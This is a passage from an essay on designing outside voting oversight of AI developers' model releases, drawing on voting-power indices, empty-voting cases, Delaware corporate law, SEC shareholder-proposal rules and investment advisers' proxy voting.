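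If voter A has 49 votes, B has 49 and C has 2, and a simple majority decides, the winning combinations are A and B, A and C, B and C, and all three together. Each pair needs both its members to win, so the three pairs produce six marks. The combination of all three adds none, because any two voters could win without the third. Each voter therefore has two of the six marks, an index of one third, even though C has only about one twenty-fifth as many votes as A.

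If two voters hold 50.1 and 49.9 per cent of the vote, the larger wins alone or with the other and is necessary both times, while the smaller is never necessary. Their indices are therefore 1 and 0, although their weights are almost identical. Anthropic's founders are in the position of the larger voter as long as they stay united.

A voter's power depends on the majority required as well as on the weights. If the vote among A, B and C required a two-thirds majority, A and B would both have to agree, and their votes would be enough without C's 2. C's index would fall from one third to zero. A developer could therefore offer an oversight body a tie-breaking vote and later remove its power by raising the majority required, without changing the number of votes the body holds.

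Banzhaf's best-known example concerned the board of Nassau County in New York, whose members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes. Banzhaf assumed that 16 of the 30 votes were enough to win, so any two of the three largest members could pass a measure and the other three had no power. But the county apparently required 19. The two members with 9 votes each would then together have 18, one short, and any of the small members could complete their majority. Calculating power in an AI oversight scheme therefore requires knowing the exact voting rule, because a difference of three votes can decide whether the small voters have any power.

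The index also treats every combination of voters as equally likely, as if each voter tossed a coin, but real voters have allies. C's vote never matters if A and B always agree, and it decides every outcome if they always disagree. At Giant Food, the two families and the holder of the extra share had 40, 40 and 20 per cent of the votes, so each had an index of one third. But the fifth director, Joseph Danzansky, had no deadlock to break from 1950 until October 1964.

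Danzansky, the company's lawyer, then voted the tie-breaking share with the Cohens for a resolution that gave him a 15-year employment contract at $67,600 a year, with options on 25,000 shares. The board made him president the same day by three votes to two, over the objections of both Lehrman directors. The Supreme Court ruled on whether the share was legal, but not on whether this use of it was proper. Evenly matched sides have reason to win over the person who decides between them, and an overseer with the deciding vote between a developer's founders and its investors could expect similar offers.

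### Votes without a stake

Outside overseers would normally have votes but no financial interest in the company. Some investors arrange this for themselves. *The New Vote Buying* (Hu and Black, 2006) calls it empty voting, which means holding substantially more votes than economic ownership. An investor can borrow shares over the record date, getting the votes while the lender keeps the gains and losses, or buy shares and sign a swap, a contract that passes the gains and losses to someone else.

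In their main example, Mylan Laboratories agreed in 2004 to buy another drug company, King Pharmaceuticals, at a substantial premium. Mylan's share price fell sharply, and its shareholders still had to approve the deal. Perry, a hedge fund, owned 7 million King shares and stood to make $28 million if the deal went through. It bought 9.9 per cent of Mylan, becoming its largest shareholder, and used swaps and other contracts to cancel its exposure to Mylan's share price. Perry could then vote for the deal as a Mylan shareholder, even though it would gain more the more Mylan overpaid.

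Mylan abandoned the purchase in early 2005 because of accounting problems at King, so Perry's votes never decided it. The SEC (2009) later charged Perry with failing to report its stake on time, and Perry paid $150,000 without admitting or denying the findings. Haas (2009) explains in *SEC Resolves Empty Voting Action Involving King-Mylan Merger* that the dispute was over which of two disclosure forms applied, one due within ten days of reaching a 5 per cent stake and the other due 45 days after the end of the year. The SEC did not charge Perry with voting, or planning to vote, against the interests of Mylan's other shareholders.

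A case from Hong Kong bears more directly on vetoes. In 2006 Henderson Land offered to buy out the minority shareholders of an affiliate, Henderson Investment, and most of them were in favour. The law let holders of 10 per cent of the freely traded shares, here about 2.5 per cent of all shares, block such a deal. Holders of 2.7 per cent voted no, and the share price fell 17 per cent the next day. Hu and Black think that one or more hedge funds had borrowed shares, voted them against the buyout, and then bet on the fall they knew was coming. If so, the funds used a veto meant to protect minority shareholders to profit from their losses.

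Hu and Black's definition of an empty voter covers an overseer with a vote and no shares, and also covers Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. But they were asking what raises a company's value for its shareholders, and explicitly left other groups aside. Even for shareholders, the $28 million Perry had at stake in King was a bigger problem than its lack of a stake in Mylan. Hu and Black also accept that empty voting can do good by moving votes to people who know more. They give the example of Laxey Partners, a fund that owned about 1 per cent of the property company British Land and borrowed enough shares to vote more than 9 per cent against what it saw as weak management.

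Defenders of disinterested trustees think that having no stake makes them better judges. In the hypothetical release above, every shareholder gains by voting for a decision that does more harm than good, but a trustee without shares does not. The Collective Intelligence Project likes trusts partly because they can put the mission above the interests of any one group of stakeholders, and it is warier of employees with a large financial stake.

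A trustee with no financial stake loses no money by approving a dangerous model without reading the evidence, or by blocking a useful one to avoid criticism. Reputation, legal duties and the threat of removal would have to give trustees the motive to vote carefully that shareholders get from the share price. Votes held without a financial stake are also cheap to buy, because the seller gives up nothing of financial value.

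On balance, overseers without shares seem better placed than shareholders to judge a safety decision, provided they have no hidden stake elsewhere. It follows from the Perry and Henderson cases that overseers should disclose their financial positions, hold none in the developer, its rivals or its main suppliers, and be unable to lend or sell their votes. The ban on holding positions should include bets on a fall in the share price, since an overseer about to block a major release would know the bad news before the market did. Danzansky's promotion suggests also banning overseers from working for the developer for some years afterwards.

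### Ways to weigh stakeholders

Suppose a developer plans to release a model that is very good at translation and finding flaws in software. Three groups want a say: a million subscribers, 90,000 translators and 10,000 people who defend hospital networks. The table gives each group's percentage of the vote under six rules, assuming each group votes as a block. The figures for harm and expertise are invented.

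| Rule | Subscribers | Translators | Hospital defenders | Who can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per person | 90.9 | 8.2 | 0.9 | Subscribers alone |
| Square root of membership | 71.4 | 21.4 | 7.1 | Subscribers alone |
| Equal groups | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | Any two groups |
| Exposure to harm | 10 | 45 | 45 | Any two groups |
| Expertise in security | 10 | 5 | 85 | Hospital defenders alone |
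| Separate consent | None needed | None needed | None needed | Only all three together |

Weighting groups equally and weighting them by exposure to harm produce very different weights but the same power, because any two groups voting together win under both methods. Translators would gain no power by raising their share from 33 to 45 per cent. Lionel Penrose proposed the square-root rule in 1946 to give people in large and small groups the same chance of affecting the result. It fails here because one group still has a majority after the adjustment.

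Giving each group the same weight avoids having to measure anyone's suffering or competence, and it keeps the largest group from dominating the rest. Partnerships also start from equal votes because the rule is easy to run. But the result then depends on who draws up the list of groups. If one of five groups splits into five organisations with the same views, it goes from one vote in five to five in nine, which is a majority. A developer could do the same by funding friendly user associations. The charter would need a test for when two organisations count as one, and someone other than the developer to apply it.

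Weighting votes by **exposure to harm** best fits the principle that people who bear a risk should have a say in it, and it is the closest equivalent to a shareholder's residual claim. But it is very hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Cohen and Suzor (2024) point out in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that the public affected by such models keeps changing as people find new uses for them. Weights set before a release would miss anyone whose exposure nobody had foreseen. Every group would also have reason to exaggerate its risk. If the developer's own risk assessment set the weights, the developer could reduce its opponents' votes by predicting that they would not be harmed.

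Quadratic voting is meant to avoid the measurement problem by letting people show how much they care. Each voter gets a budget of credits, and casting several votes on one question uses the square of that number in credits, so three votes use nine credits. Cohen and Suzor object that this does not restrain a majority that feels strongly. Quadratic voting also rewards false identities, because someone who splits nine credits across nine accounts gets nine votes instead of three.

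**Expertise.** The hospital defenders would understand a security evaluation far better than most subscribers. But people who know how likely an attack is don't necessarily know how much risk a patient should accept for a better translator. Many relevant experts also work for AI developers, take their grants or hope to be hired by them, and a developer could further reduce the number of independent experts by hiring its best-informed critics. Whoever certifies the experts also controls the vote. Expertise seems more useful as a qualification for the delegates voters choose than as a source of extra votes.

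With **separate class votes**, each class votes by itself, and a decision needs the consent of every class. Company law already uses such votes, and they avoid the need to state how many dollars of profit equal one injured person. They also give small groups real power. If a founder has 50.1 per cent of the ordinary votes and a release also needs the consent of an outside class, the founder and the outside class each have a Banzhaf index of one half, even if the outside class has only one share. The other shareholders have an index of zero.

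Giving every group a veto can deadlock decisions. If each of five voting classes would independently approve four releases in five, all five would approve only about one release in three. A single outside class, with several groups voting inside it, is therefore safer. A veto also favors the default outcome, which is whatever happens when the classes disagree. Requiring the outside class's consent for a release keeps a disputed model back, but requiring both outsiders and shareholders to consent to a new safeguard lets the shareholders block it.

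When turnout is low, a small, determined faction can control a class's vote. Under Delaware's default quorum and majority rules, just over a quarter of the class can consent on behalf of the whole class. With the lowest quorum the law allows, just over a sixth can. A developer could therefore get a release approved in the name of all the outsiders by winning over only that fraction of them. Raising the quorum makes this harder, but it also lets opponents block a release by staying away.

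## Choosing which safety questions go to a vote

Outside voters who can veto dangerous releases have little power if the developer alone decides which releases are dangerous, because they can vote only on the questions the developer chooses to put to them. Company law leaves most business decisions out of shareholder votes, and some of the reasons for this also apply to safety decisions.

### What shareholders can decide

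Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code puts a company's board in charge of its business, except where the Code or the company's charter provides otherwise. Shareholders elect directors, approve mergers and vote on amendments to the charter. In Delaware and most other states, only the board can start an amendment, according to *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. Shareholder votes on almost everything else are only advisory.

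Shareholders can change the bylaws, a company's internal rules, without the board's agreement, but Delaware law limits what a bylaw can do. In *CA v. AFSCME*, a pension fund proposed a bylaw requiring the software company CA to repay the reasonable expenses of shareholders who ran their own candidates for the board and won at least one seat. The Delaware Supreme Court held that shareholders may use bylaws to regulate how a board makes decisions, but not to make those decisions. This bylaw concerned the election process, so it was a proper subject for a vote. The court still found it unlawful because it would have forced directors to pay even when their legal duties forbade it.

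Shareholders could probably require a board to read an outside evaluator's report before it approves a release. They probably could not use a bylaw to require shareholder approval of the release, since the Congressional Research Service thinks a shareholder vote on product offerings might intrude too far on the board's powers.

| Route | Who can start it | Binding? | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
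| Election of directors | Shareholders | Yes | Only if the new directors act |
| Charter amendment | The board, with shareholders' approval | Yes | Yes |
| Bylaw | Shareholders or, usually, the board | Yes, on procedure | Probably not |
| Contract under section 122(18) | The board and a shareholder | Yes | Yes, within limits |
| Advisory proposal | Shareholders | No | Only by persuasion |

### Two ways to make consent binding

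The more secure way to give outsiders a binding vote is to write it into the charter, because section 141(a) allows a charter to limit the board's authority. A clause could require consent from outsiders holding a separate class of shares before the riskiest releases. The board could not remove the clause on its own, and Delaware law gives the holders of a class of shares a separate vote on amendments that would harm the class's rights. But the board has to propose the clause, so outsiders would need a willing developer or pressure from a government.

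The other way is a contract. Delaware widened this option in 2024 after a dispute over the investment bank Moelis & Company. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The “Section 122 Revolution” and What to Do About It* recounts that an agreement with the company gave its founder a veto over all board decisions, and that the judge ruled it invalid because it took away too much of the directors' freedom to decide. Many lawyers objected because such agreements were becoming common, and less than six months after the ruling, the state legislature had added section 122(18) to the Code. A Delaware Courts opinion in a separate case describes another founder, who wanted to sell most of his stake and keep control. His contract required the company to get his written approval for a long list of actions as long as he and his affiliates owned at least 10 per cent of the shares.

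Jenner & Block's *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations* lists the promises a company can now make: not to do something, to get someone's consent first, or to guarantee that it or someone else will act in a certain way. The wording quoted by the law firm Quinn Emanuel requires the other party to the contract to be a current or prospective shareholder, or a beneficial owner. But the consent can come from "one or more persons or bodies", and the wording doesn't state that they must own shares. A developer could therefore sign a contract with a charity that holds one share and promise not to release certain models without the approval of a separate safety council.

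According to the Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2024), a term in such a contract is unenforceable if it conflicts with the company's charter, or if Delaware law would not allow the same term in a charter. The contract should therefore forbid the developer from proposing charter amendments that would undermine it. In *Seavitt v. N-Able, Inc* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery found many terms of a similar agreement invalid under the older law and noted that the new section could change the result for only some of them. Directors also keep their legal duties when they sign, so shareholders could still sue them for giving away too much.

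### How small shareholders reached the ballot

Consent rights help only the people who negotiated them. For other shareholders, the main way to raise a question has been SEC Rule 14a-8, which requires a public company to include qualifying shareholder proposals in its proxy materials. The SEC adopted the first version in 1942. By then most shareholders voted by proxy before the meeting, so a proposal raised only at the meeting had almost no chance of passing.

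The requirements for submitting a shareholder proposal are modest. A shareholder qualifies with $2,000 of stock held for three years, $15,000 held for two, or $25,000 held for one. Each shareholder may submit one proposal per meeting, of no more than 500 words including any supporting statement, and must present it in person or send a representative. The Congressional Research Service cites some estimates that about 98 per cent of proposals in a typical year are advisory. This is because a proposal that ordered the board to make a business decision would usually be improper under state law.

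Companies can exclude a shareholder proposal on any of 13 substantive grounds. The most important for AI is the "ordinary business" exclusion, which is meant to let managers run the company. The SEC added it in 1954, and regulators have never found a stable way to apply it. When shareholders asked Dow Chemical to stop making napalm during the Vietnam War, Dow argued that the request both interfered with ordinary business and promoted a political cause. A federal appeals court worried in 1970 that companies could use these two arguments to exclude "practically any" proposal as either too specific or too general.

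In 1976 the SEC decided that proposals with significant policy implications generally fell outside the exclusion for ordinary business. In 1992 its staff let the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel omit a proposal for a policy against discrimination based on sexual orientation. The staff had found the line between ordinary employment matters and social policy "increasingly difficult to draw", so they allowed companies to exclude every proposal about the general workforce. The SEC reversed that position in 1998. Since 2017 its approach to social and environmental proposals has changed with each presidential administration.

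A proposal to delay a particular model would raise the same difficulty more sharply, because releasing models is an AI developer's most ordinary business and may also be its most consequential. An outside voting scheme that excluded "ordinary" decisions could therefore exclude nearly everything its voters were supposed to oversee. It would be better to define eligible questions by their possible effects, for example by including the release of any model that crosses a named capability threshold.

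Revenue is also a poor measure of a safety question's importance. Another exclusion covers proposals about operations that account for less than 5 per cent of a company's assets, earnings and sales, unless they are otherwise significant to the business. In 1985 a court ordered the food company Iroquois Brands to print a proposal about the cruelty of force-feeding geese for foie gras, although the product brought in only $79,000 of its $141 million in annual revenue. A biology tool with a few hundred customers might similarly account for a large part of an AI developer's risk but almost none of its sales.

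### The SEC gives up its role as referee

Companies that wanted to exclude a proposal used to ask the SEC's staff for a "no-action" letter, which stated that the staff would not recommend legal action against them. These letters were not binding, but most companies and shareholders accepted them as final. In November 2025 the staff stopped giving their views on most exclusions, and on 14 August 2026 they stopped responding to no-action requests. The SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026) explains that the staff needed the time to review companies' filings and had already published extensive guidance. Companies that exclude a proposal must still notify the SEC and explain why.

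Investors who use Rule 14a-8 wanted the SEC staff to resume its reviews. In its *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (2026), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the Council of Institutional Investors called the staff a fair arbiter whose reviews helped both companies and shareholders. SEC chairman Paul Atkins disagreed, saying in remarks reported by ESG Dive that the staff's absence in the 2025–26 season "did not create the chaos that many feared".

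The early figures support Atkins. Hunter (2026), in *SEC Hangs Up Its Whistle on Shareholder Proposals*, cites a count by the law firm Freshfields that found 66 per cent of known proposals had reached the ballot by mid-June 2026, up from 59 per cent a year earlier. Shareholders filed six federal lawsuits over exclusions that season, and five ended in their favour. But companies may have been cautious while waiting to see what the courts and the SEC would do, and the SEC's staff had not yet withdrawn completely. The lawsuits also suggest that companies had weak grounds for some exclusions, and a shareholder with $2,000 of stock can rarely afford to prove that in court.

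### The proposal to end the rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, mainly on the ground that Congress never gave it the power to decide which subjects deserve a shareholder vote. The SEC's fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), adds that the rule forces the Commission to interpret state law and has discouraged states and companies from developing their own rules. In *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8*, Atkins (2026) denies that the SEC is trying to silence shareholders and expects states to compete for companies by designing sensible systems for shareholder proposals.

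Opponents fear that states would compete for managers instead. In *SEC shareholder proposal changes*, Webb and Gambetta (2026) report warnings of a "race to bottom". Ballotpedia notes that under a new Texas law, investors could need as much as $1 million in shares to file a proposal. In *Lobby Day*, a set of talking points against the change, McRitchie (2026) objects that shareholders' rights would depend partly on bylaws that boards can often rewrite without a vote. He also criticises the SEC for estimating that companies would save $39.6 million a year, about $49,000 per proposal, while putting no dollar value on what the proposals achieve.

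Brett McDonnell, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, sees some value in letting companies experiment with different rules, but only if shareholders have a central role in writing them (*Rule 14a-8 Permits Precatory Proposals*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026).

The rule remains in force for now. The public comment period closed on 20 November, and the SEC could take its final vote before the 2027 annual meeting season. Opponents would probably sue, and a court could suspend the change while it considered the case.

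Shareholders had used some version of this rule for 84 years, but their access to the ballot still depended on an agency that could withdraw it. Outsiders' right to propose AI safety questions would be more secure in a developer's charter, where neither the board nor a regulator could remove it alone. When the SEC's staff stopped answering, the company that wanted to exclude the question got to decide whether to exclude it. The charter should therefore also name an independent referee for disputes, set a short deadline for rulings, and put a question on the ballot if the referee misses the deadline.

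If anyone can put a question on the ballot, voters may face too many. In 1982 the SEC considered replacing most of its grounds for excluding shareholder proposals with a cap on the number at each company, but commenters disliked the suggestion that a lottery might choose among them. A signature requirement would suit outside voters better than a lottery or a wealth test. In an electorate of a million, a 1 per cent requirement would mean 10,000 signatures, which an organised group could collect but one person with an eccentric proposal probably could not.

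### What advisory votes achieve

Boards may ignore advisory votes, but they have often followed them. In 2002, 61 per cent of the large US companies in the S&P 500 index had staggered boards, which let shareholders replace only some directors each year. By 2022, after years of advisory proposals against the practice, 12 per cent did. One study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that after 2002 companies carried out more than 40 per cent of proposals with majority support, nearly double the earlier rate.

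Boards had a practical reason to heed majority shareholder votes, because the same shareholders could threaten the directors' jobs. From the late 1990s, pension funds campaigned against directors who ignored such votes, and in 2000 ISS began recommending that its clients withhold their votes from those directors.

McDonnell also argues that advisory proposals tend to make companies more valuable. He relies on studies that compare companies where a proposal barely passed with those where one barely failed. These companies are otherwise likely to be similar, so a later difference in value is probably due to the proposal. In one of the studies, which McRitchie cites, passing a governance proposal came with a 1.3 per cent gain in the share price beyond what market movements would predict. This is good evidence that shareholders can pick governance reforms that benefit themselves, but we can infer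 little from it about whether they would make good safety decisions, where much of the benefit would go to other people.

Support for social and environmental proposals has been much less steady. It was in single figures from 2000 to 2008. In 2021, 46 per cent of the environmental proposals that went to a vote won a majority, but support then fell again. Companies sometimes change even when a proposal gets few votes. In 1970 activists asked General Motors shareholders to enlarge the company's board and set up a committee on corporate responsibility. Both proposals received less than 3 per cent, but within months the company had appointed its first African-American director and created board committees on environmental and social matters. The publicity probably mattered more than the vote, although the ballot gave the activists an opportunity to attract it.

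Shareholders of large technology companies have used Rule 14a-8 to ask for reports on the risks of AI. When a founder controls most of the votes and opposes a proposal, the published percentage understates its support among other shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta, so a proposal he opposes can get at most about 40 per cent. If all shares vote and such a proposal receives 20 per cent, about half of the other shareholders' votes were in favour.

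Low turnout among the other shareholders makes the gap larger. Suppose Zuckerberg casts 60 votes against a proposal and the other shareholders cast only 30 of their 40. If the proposal gets 20 per cent of the vote, it has 18 votes, which is 60 per cent of those cast by the other shareholders. A developer should therefore publish the result with and without its founders' votes. But even a clear majority of independent shareholders could not vote the directors out, which was the threat that made other boards listen.

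### How long a safety decision can wait

Leading AI developers release several models a year, sometimes only weeks apart, but shareholder proposals move far more slowly. A proposal must reach the company at least 120 days before the anniversary of its previous proxy statement. If a company sends out its statement every 10 April and meets every 20 May, the deadline is 11 December, 160 days before the meeting. A shareholder alarmed by a model released on 12 December would have to wait about 17 months for a vote.

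A vote that the developer calls can be faster. Companies ordinarily have to contact brokers at least 20 business days before the record date to find out how many beneficial owners need the voting materials, and the record date must fall at least 10 days before the meeting, which adds up to about 38 calendar days. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026) reports that a second SEC proposal, issued the same day, would cut the broker notice period to five business days. The minimum would then be about 17 calendar days, and voters would have perhaps ten of them to consider the question.

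A small body can act much sooner. Delaware law lets shareholders approve an action by signing a written consent instead of holding a meeting, unless the charter forbids it. A council that held the only share in an outside class could study a model while the developer was still testing it, then sign or refuse to sign the consent on the day the tests finished.

Some decisions should not wait even that long. If criminals are using a model to attack hospitals, its developer should be able to withdraw it or tighten its safeguards at once. Only decisions that increase risk, such as releasing a model or loosening a safeguard, should need consent. A developer might still cite an emergency as a reason to loosen a safeguard, for example to help defenders study an attack. The charter could allow this for a few days, after which the old safeguard would return unless the outside voters approved the change.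 Restoring the safeguard would not work if the developer had published the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), because nobody can recall every downloaded copy. The outside voters would therefore have to consent before publication.

### Secrecy and inside information

Developers also have good reasons to keep private some of the evidence that voters would need in a public vote on a release. To judge a model that can attack computer networks, for example, a voter would want to know which attacks succeeded, which safeguards failed and how testers got around them. Sending those results to a million people would effectively publish them, but if voters saw only a reassuring summary, they would be voting on whether they trusted its author.

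Securities law adds another obstacle for developers with publicly traded shares. News that a developer is about to release a major model, or that overseers have blocked one, could easily move its share price. People who learn such news in confidence cannot legally trade on it. Under the SEC's Regulation FD, a company that gives important unpublished information to shareholders who are likely to trade must generally publish it, unless those shareholders agree to keep it confidential. Collecting and enforcing such agreements across a large electorate isn't practical. Investors and rivals would learn from the mere announcement of a special vote that something unusual had happened.

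A council of about ten people could sign confidentiality agreements, give up trading shares in AI companies and inspect the evidence on the developer's premises. The voters they represent could not see that evidence, so they would struggle to tell a sound approval from a careless one. The council could help by publishing its members' votes and reasons six months after each decision, leaving out details useful to attackers, so that voters could use the record at the next election.

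### Votes on releases, policies and overseers

Outside voters could decide whether to release a particular model, whether to change the release policy, or who sits on the body that oversees releases.

| Question | When it arises | Time for a decision | Evidence voters need | Suitable voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should this model be released? | Several times a year | Days or weeks | Confidential test results | A small elected council |
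| Should this safety policy change? | Occasionally | A month or more | Both texts, and what the change would have allowed | All outside voters or their delegates |
| Who should sit on the council? | On fixed dates | Months | Candidates' records and financial interests | All outside voters |

A veto would have its most direct effect on single releases, but a mass vote would work worst there. Voters would need secret evidence that most of them couldn't interpret, and the result might arrive after a competitor had released something similar. Frequent ballots would probably also lower turnout, making it easier for the developer's supporters to win. The council is better placed to decide on single releases, although its members would need technical staff who do not work for the developer.

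Safety policies suit a wider vote because they change less often and their text can be public. Suppose a developer's policy forbids release if a model helps novices complete a dangerous laboratory task in more than 5 per cent of trials, and management wants to raise the limit to 10 per cent. Voters can understand the choice, especially if the developer lists the past models that would have failed the old test and passed the new one. Experts can debate the change in public for a month without helping attackers much.

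But management could leave the limit at 5 per cent and make the test easier to pass, for example by giving the novices less time. The vote should therefore also cover changes to the test methods, or an outside institute should control those methods. Federal proxy rules stop companies from combining separate proposals in one vote. An AI scheme needs the same rule so that a developer cannot attach a weaker safeguard to a popular new feature.

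Elections to the council involve the least secrecy and can follow a fixed calendar. Electing directors is also the form of control that shareholders have used most successfully, since even their advisory votes gained much of their force from it. But voters choose council members without knowing which decisions those members will face. A candidate who promises caution may become friendly with the developer's staff, or lose interest, long before the next election. Outside voters should therefore be able to petition for a recall vote, and the developer should not be able to keep the recall off the ballot.

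## How investment advisers vote for their clients

A council elected to oversee an AI developer would mostly vote on behalf of people who had given it no instructions. Investment advisers already do this for millions of savers. The best-known are BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which run very large index funds (funds that hold the companies in a published index). State Street Investment Management voted on more than 212,400 management proposals at over 24,600 meetings in one year, according to its *Stewardship Report 2025*. Many of BlackRock's clients could vote for themselves, but BlackRock's *Investment Stewardship Voting Spotlight* reports that clients with more than three quarters of its public equity assets leave the voting to the firm.

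### What an adviser owes its clients

Advisers' main voting duties come from Rule 206(4)-6, which the SEC adopted in 2003. Under the official text in eCFR's *Proxy voting*, a registered adviser that votes clients' shares commits a fraudulent practice unless it has written policies reasonably designed to ensure that it votes in clients' best interest, describes those policies to clients, and tells them how to find out how it voted. The policies must explain how the adviser handles material conflicts between its interests and its clients'. Advisers must also keep records of their voting, according to FindLaw's *Investment Advisers Required To Adopt Proxy Voting Policies And Procedure*.

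Conflicts of interest are common because many advisers belong to large financial groups, as JD Supra's *What Investment Advisers Need to Know* points out. Another part of the group may be trying to win business from the company whose directors the adviser is voting on.

The rule governs how an adviser decides, not which way it votes, so an adviser that studied each shareholder proposal and then opposed them all would probably comply. By contrast, one fund adviser had a standing order to vote with management and against every shareholder proposal. The SEC accused it of departing from its disclosed practices and failing to determine whether its votes were in its clients' best interests, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *Adviser Sanctioned for Disclosure Issues and Inadequate Proxy Voting Policies*. The adviser settled, and two SEC commissioners dissented.

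The SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (2019) also lets a client and adviser agree that the adviser will vote only in limited circumstances or not at all, provided the client gives informed consent. Even an adviser with full authority may skip a vote that would cost the client more than the client was likely to gain. Roisman (2019), then an SEC commissioner, noted that fund boards could limit voting for this reason. In a mutual fund the client is the fund itself, so its board can agree to less voting without asking each saver.

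Many advisers nonetheless vote on everything. Daly (2026), in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, traced the habit to a 1988 letter in which the US Department of Labor treated voting as part of managing a pension plan's shares. Daly directs the SEC's Division of Investment Management but was giving personal views. Daly said advisers need not vote every proxy if their client agreements allow it and they disclose what they are doing. In Daly's view, managers who pick companies individually should generally vote on fundamental matters, but index fund managers should ask whether taking positions on votes fits a mandate to copy an index. Dechert's *SEC IM Director Shares Views on Proxy Voting* suggests that advisers who don't vote consider documenting why this is best for their clients.

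Abstaining would save index managers money, but it would also give everyone else's votes more weight. If a founder has 30 per cent of a company's votes and index managers have 25 per cent, the founder's share of the votes cast rises to 40 per cent when the index managers abstain.

Mutual funds report their votes to the SEC each year on Form N-PX, which is public, so savers can check how a fund voted. The form covers the 12 months to 30 June and is due by the end of August, so the public may not learn of a vote cast in early July until almost 14 months later. Funds do not have to give their reasons on the form.

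### Why an adviser may study too little

In 2019, the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argued that index fund managers have too little reason to spend money on voting well, because the manager pays for the research while clients receive nearly all of the benefit.

Suppose an adviser's clients own $1 billion of a company's shares and pay a fee of 0.05 per cent a year. If a better vote raises the company's value by 1 per cent, the clients gain $10 million, and the adviser gains 0.05 per cent of that in extra fees, or $5,000 a year. A $50,000 study of how to vote would be well worth the money for the clients, but the adviser would need ten years to recover the cost. If the adviser's votes had only a one in ten chance of changing the result, the study would be worth an expected $1 million to the clients and $500 a year to the adviser.

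Competition makes the problem worse for index funds, because a rival that tracks the same index holds the same shares and gets the same gain without paying for the study. Opposing management can also be expensive. If the company pays the adviser $1 million a year to run its employees' pension plan, losing that contract would cost 200 times what the better vote would earn.

The largest managers can spread the cost of their research over thousands of companies. BlackRock had $8.79 trillion in index equity at the end of June 2026. If better research on board elections raised the value of all these holdings by 0.1 per cent, a fee of 0.05 per cent on the gain would bring in about $4.4 million a year, enough to pay for a team of specialists. This works for questions that come up at many companies, but much less well for a question that comes up only at a few AI developers.

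Daly expects that AI agents will soon be able to review hundreds of proxy statements against an investor's stated values at almost no cost, which would make careful voting cheaper. However, a council that used a developer's own model to assess that developer's releases would have a new conflict of interest to manage.

Advisers also have reputations to protect. Governance Intelligence's *Material focus* reports that the pension fund PME left BlackRock over climate action and its voting record, the second European pension fund the firm had lost. Losing a client of that size costs far more than $5,000, but few savers have enough money or time to make such a threat. Reputational pressures can also conflict. *Voting Choice* (Malenko and Malenko, 2023) quotes a report that activists wanted large managers to press companies harder on climate and diversity, while right-wing US politicians thought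 the managers already focused too much on these issues.

The reply most relevant to AI is that an index fund owns a slice of the whole market. In the earlier example, a release would earn shareholders $2 billion but carry a 1 per cent chance of an accident that destroyed the $100 billion developer. Someone who owned only the developer would vote for it. A fund that owned the same percentage of every listed company would vote against it if the accident would also do more than $100 billion of damage to the other companies, because the expected loss would then exceed $2 billion. The fund would still ignore any harm that fell on people and public services rather than listed companies. This broader interest also belongs to the fund's clients, while the adviser still collects only 0.05 per cent of any loss its vote prevents.

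### How the largest managers vote

The Society for Corporate Governance's *Vanguard Releases Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) reports that in the US in 2025, Vanguard voted on 35,871 proposals at 4,016 companies and supported none of the 241 environmental and social shareholder proposals it evaluated. State Street sided with management on about 82 per cent of management proposals worldwide and about 92 per cent of shareholder proposals, although more than half of the shareholder proposals were director elections.

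These records fit Bebchuk and Hirst's concern that index managers defer to companies too readily, but do not prove it. Many of the proposals may have offered investors little, and political pressure also gave managers a reason to stay out of such disputes. Still, opposing all 241 proposals looks more like a general position than a series of separate judgements.

Under its published policy, State Street does not support shareholder proposals on topics that the company itself has not found to be material to its business. It also rejects proposals that appear to impose changes in strategy or operations, such as phasing out a product. It would probably reject a proposal to delay an AI model as such a change, and the proposal would also lose State Street's support if the developer did not class the risk as material. State Street has therefore largely decided in advance to leave such questions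 to the board when it votes for savers who own part of a listed developer through its funds.

### Letting fund investors choose

The main remedy managers have tried is pass-through voting, in which a fund's investors choose how their part of its shares is voted. BlackRock began offering it to institutions in January 2022 and later extended it to some individual investors in the United States. By June 2026, investors with $923 billion were using it, about 23 per cent of the $3.96 trillion in eligible assets. That proportion has barely changed since 2022, when Markets Media's *BlackRock Expands Voting Choice to More Clients* reported a total of $530 billion, also about a quarter of the eligible assets.

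Vanguard's programme is mainly for individuals, and far fewer of them take part. Vanguard (2026) reports that participation rose in a year from 82,000 investors with $9 billion in assets to 507,000 with $151 billion. But participants held less than 4 per cent of the roughly $4 trillion that was eligible. In April Vanguard said roughly 22 million investors were eligible, so about one in 43 had chosen a policy. In the company's own research, 57 per cent of investors had said they wanted to participate in such programmes.

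State Street started its proxy voting choice programme in 2023 and had extended it to more than 80 per cent of its eligible index equity assets by September 2025. The business, then called State Street Global Advisors, announced 63 per cent growth in adoption among US fund investors and offered up to 11 outside voting policies.

BlackRock's take-up is probably higher because its clients include pension funds and insurers, which may employ people to think about voting. Most savers have no such help. A scheme for people affected by AI would have an electorate much more like Vanguard's.

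Vanguard's investors choose a general voting policy and do not vote on each question. The table gives the percentage of participating assets assigned to each policy. Some columns don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Policy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the company's board | 17 | 30 | 24 | 38 |
| Follow the fund's own policy | 36 | 43 | 35 | 28 |
| Egan-Jones, focused on wealth | Not offered | Not offered | 23 | 22 |
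| Glass Lewis, focused on environmental and social issues | 45 | 24 | 18 | 12 |
| Mirror voting | Not offered | Not offered | 1 | 1 |
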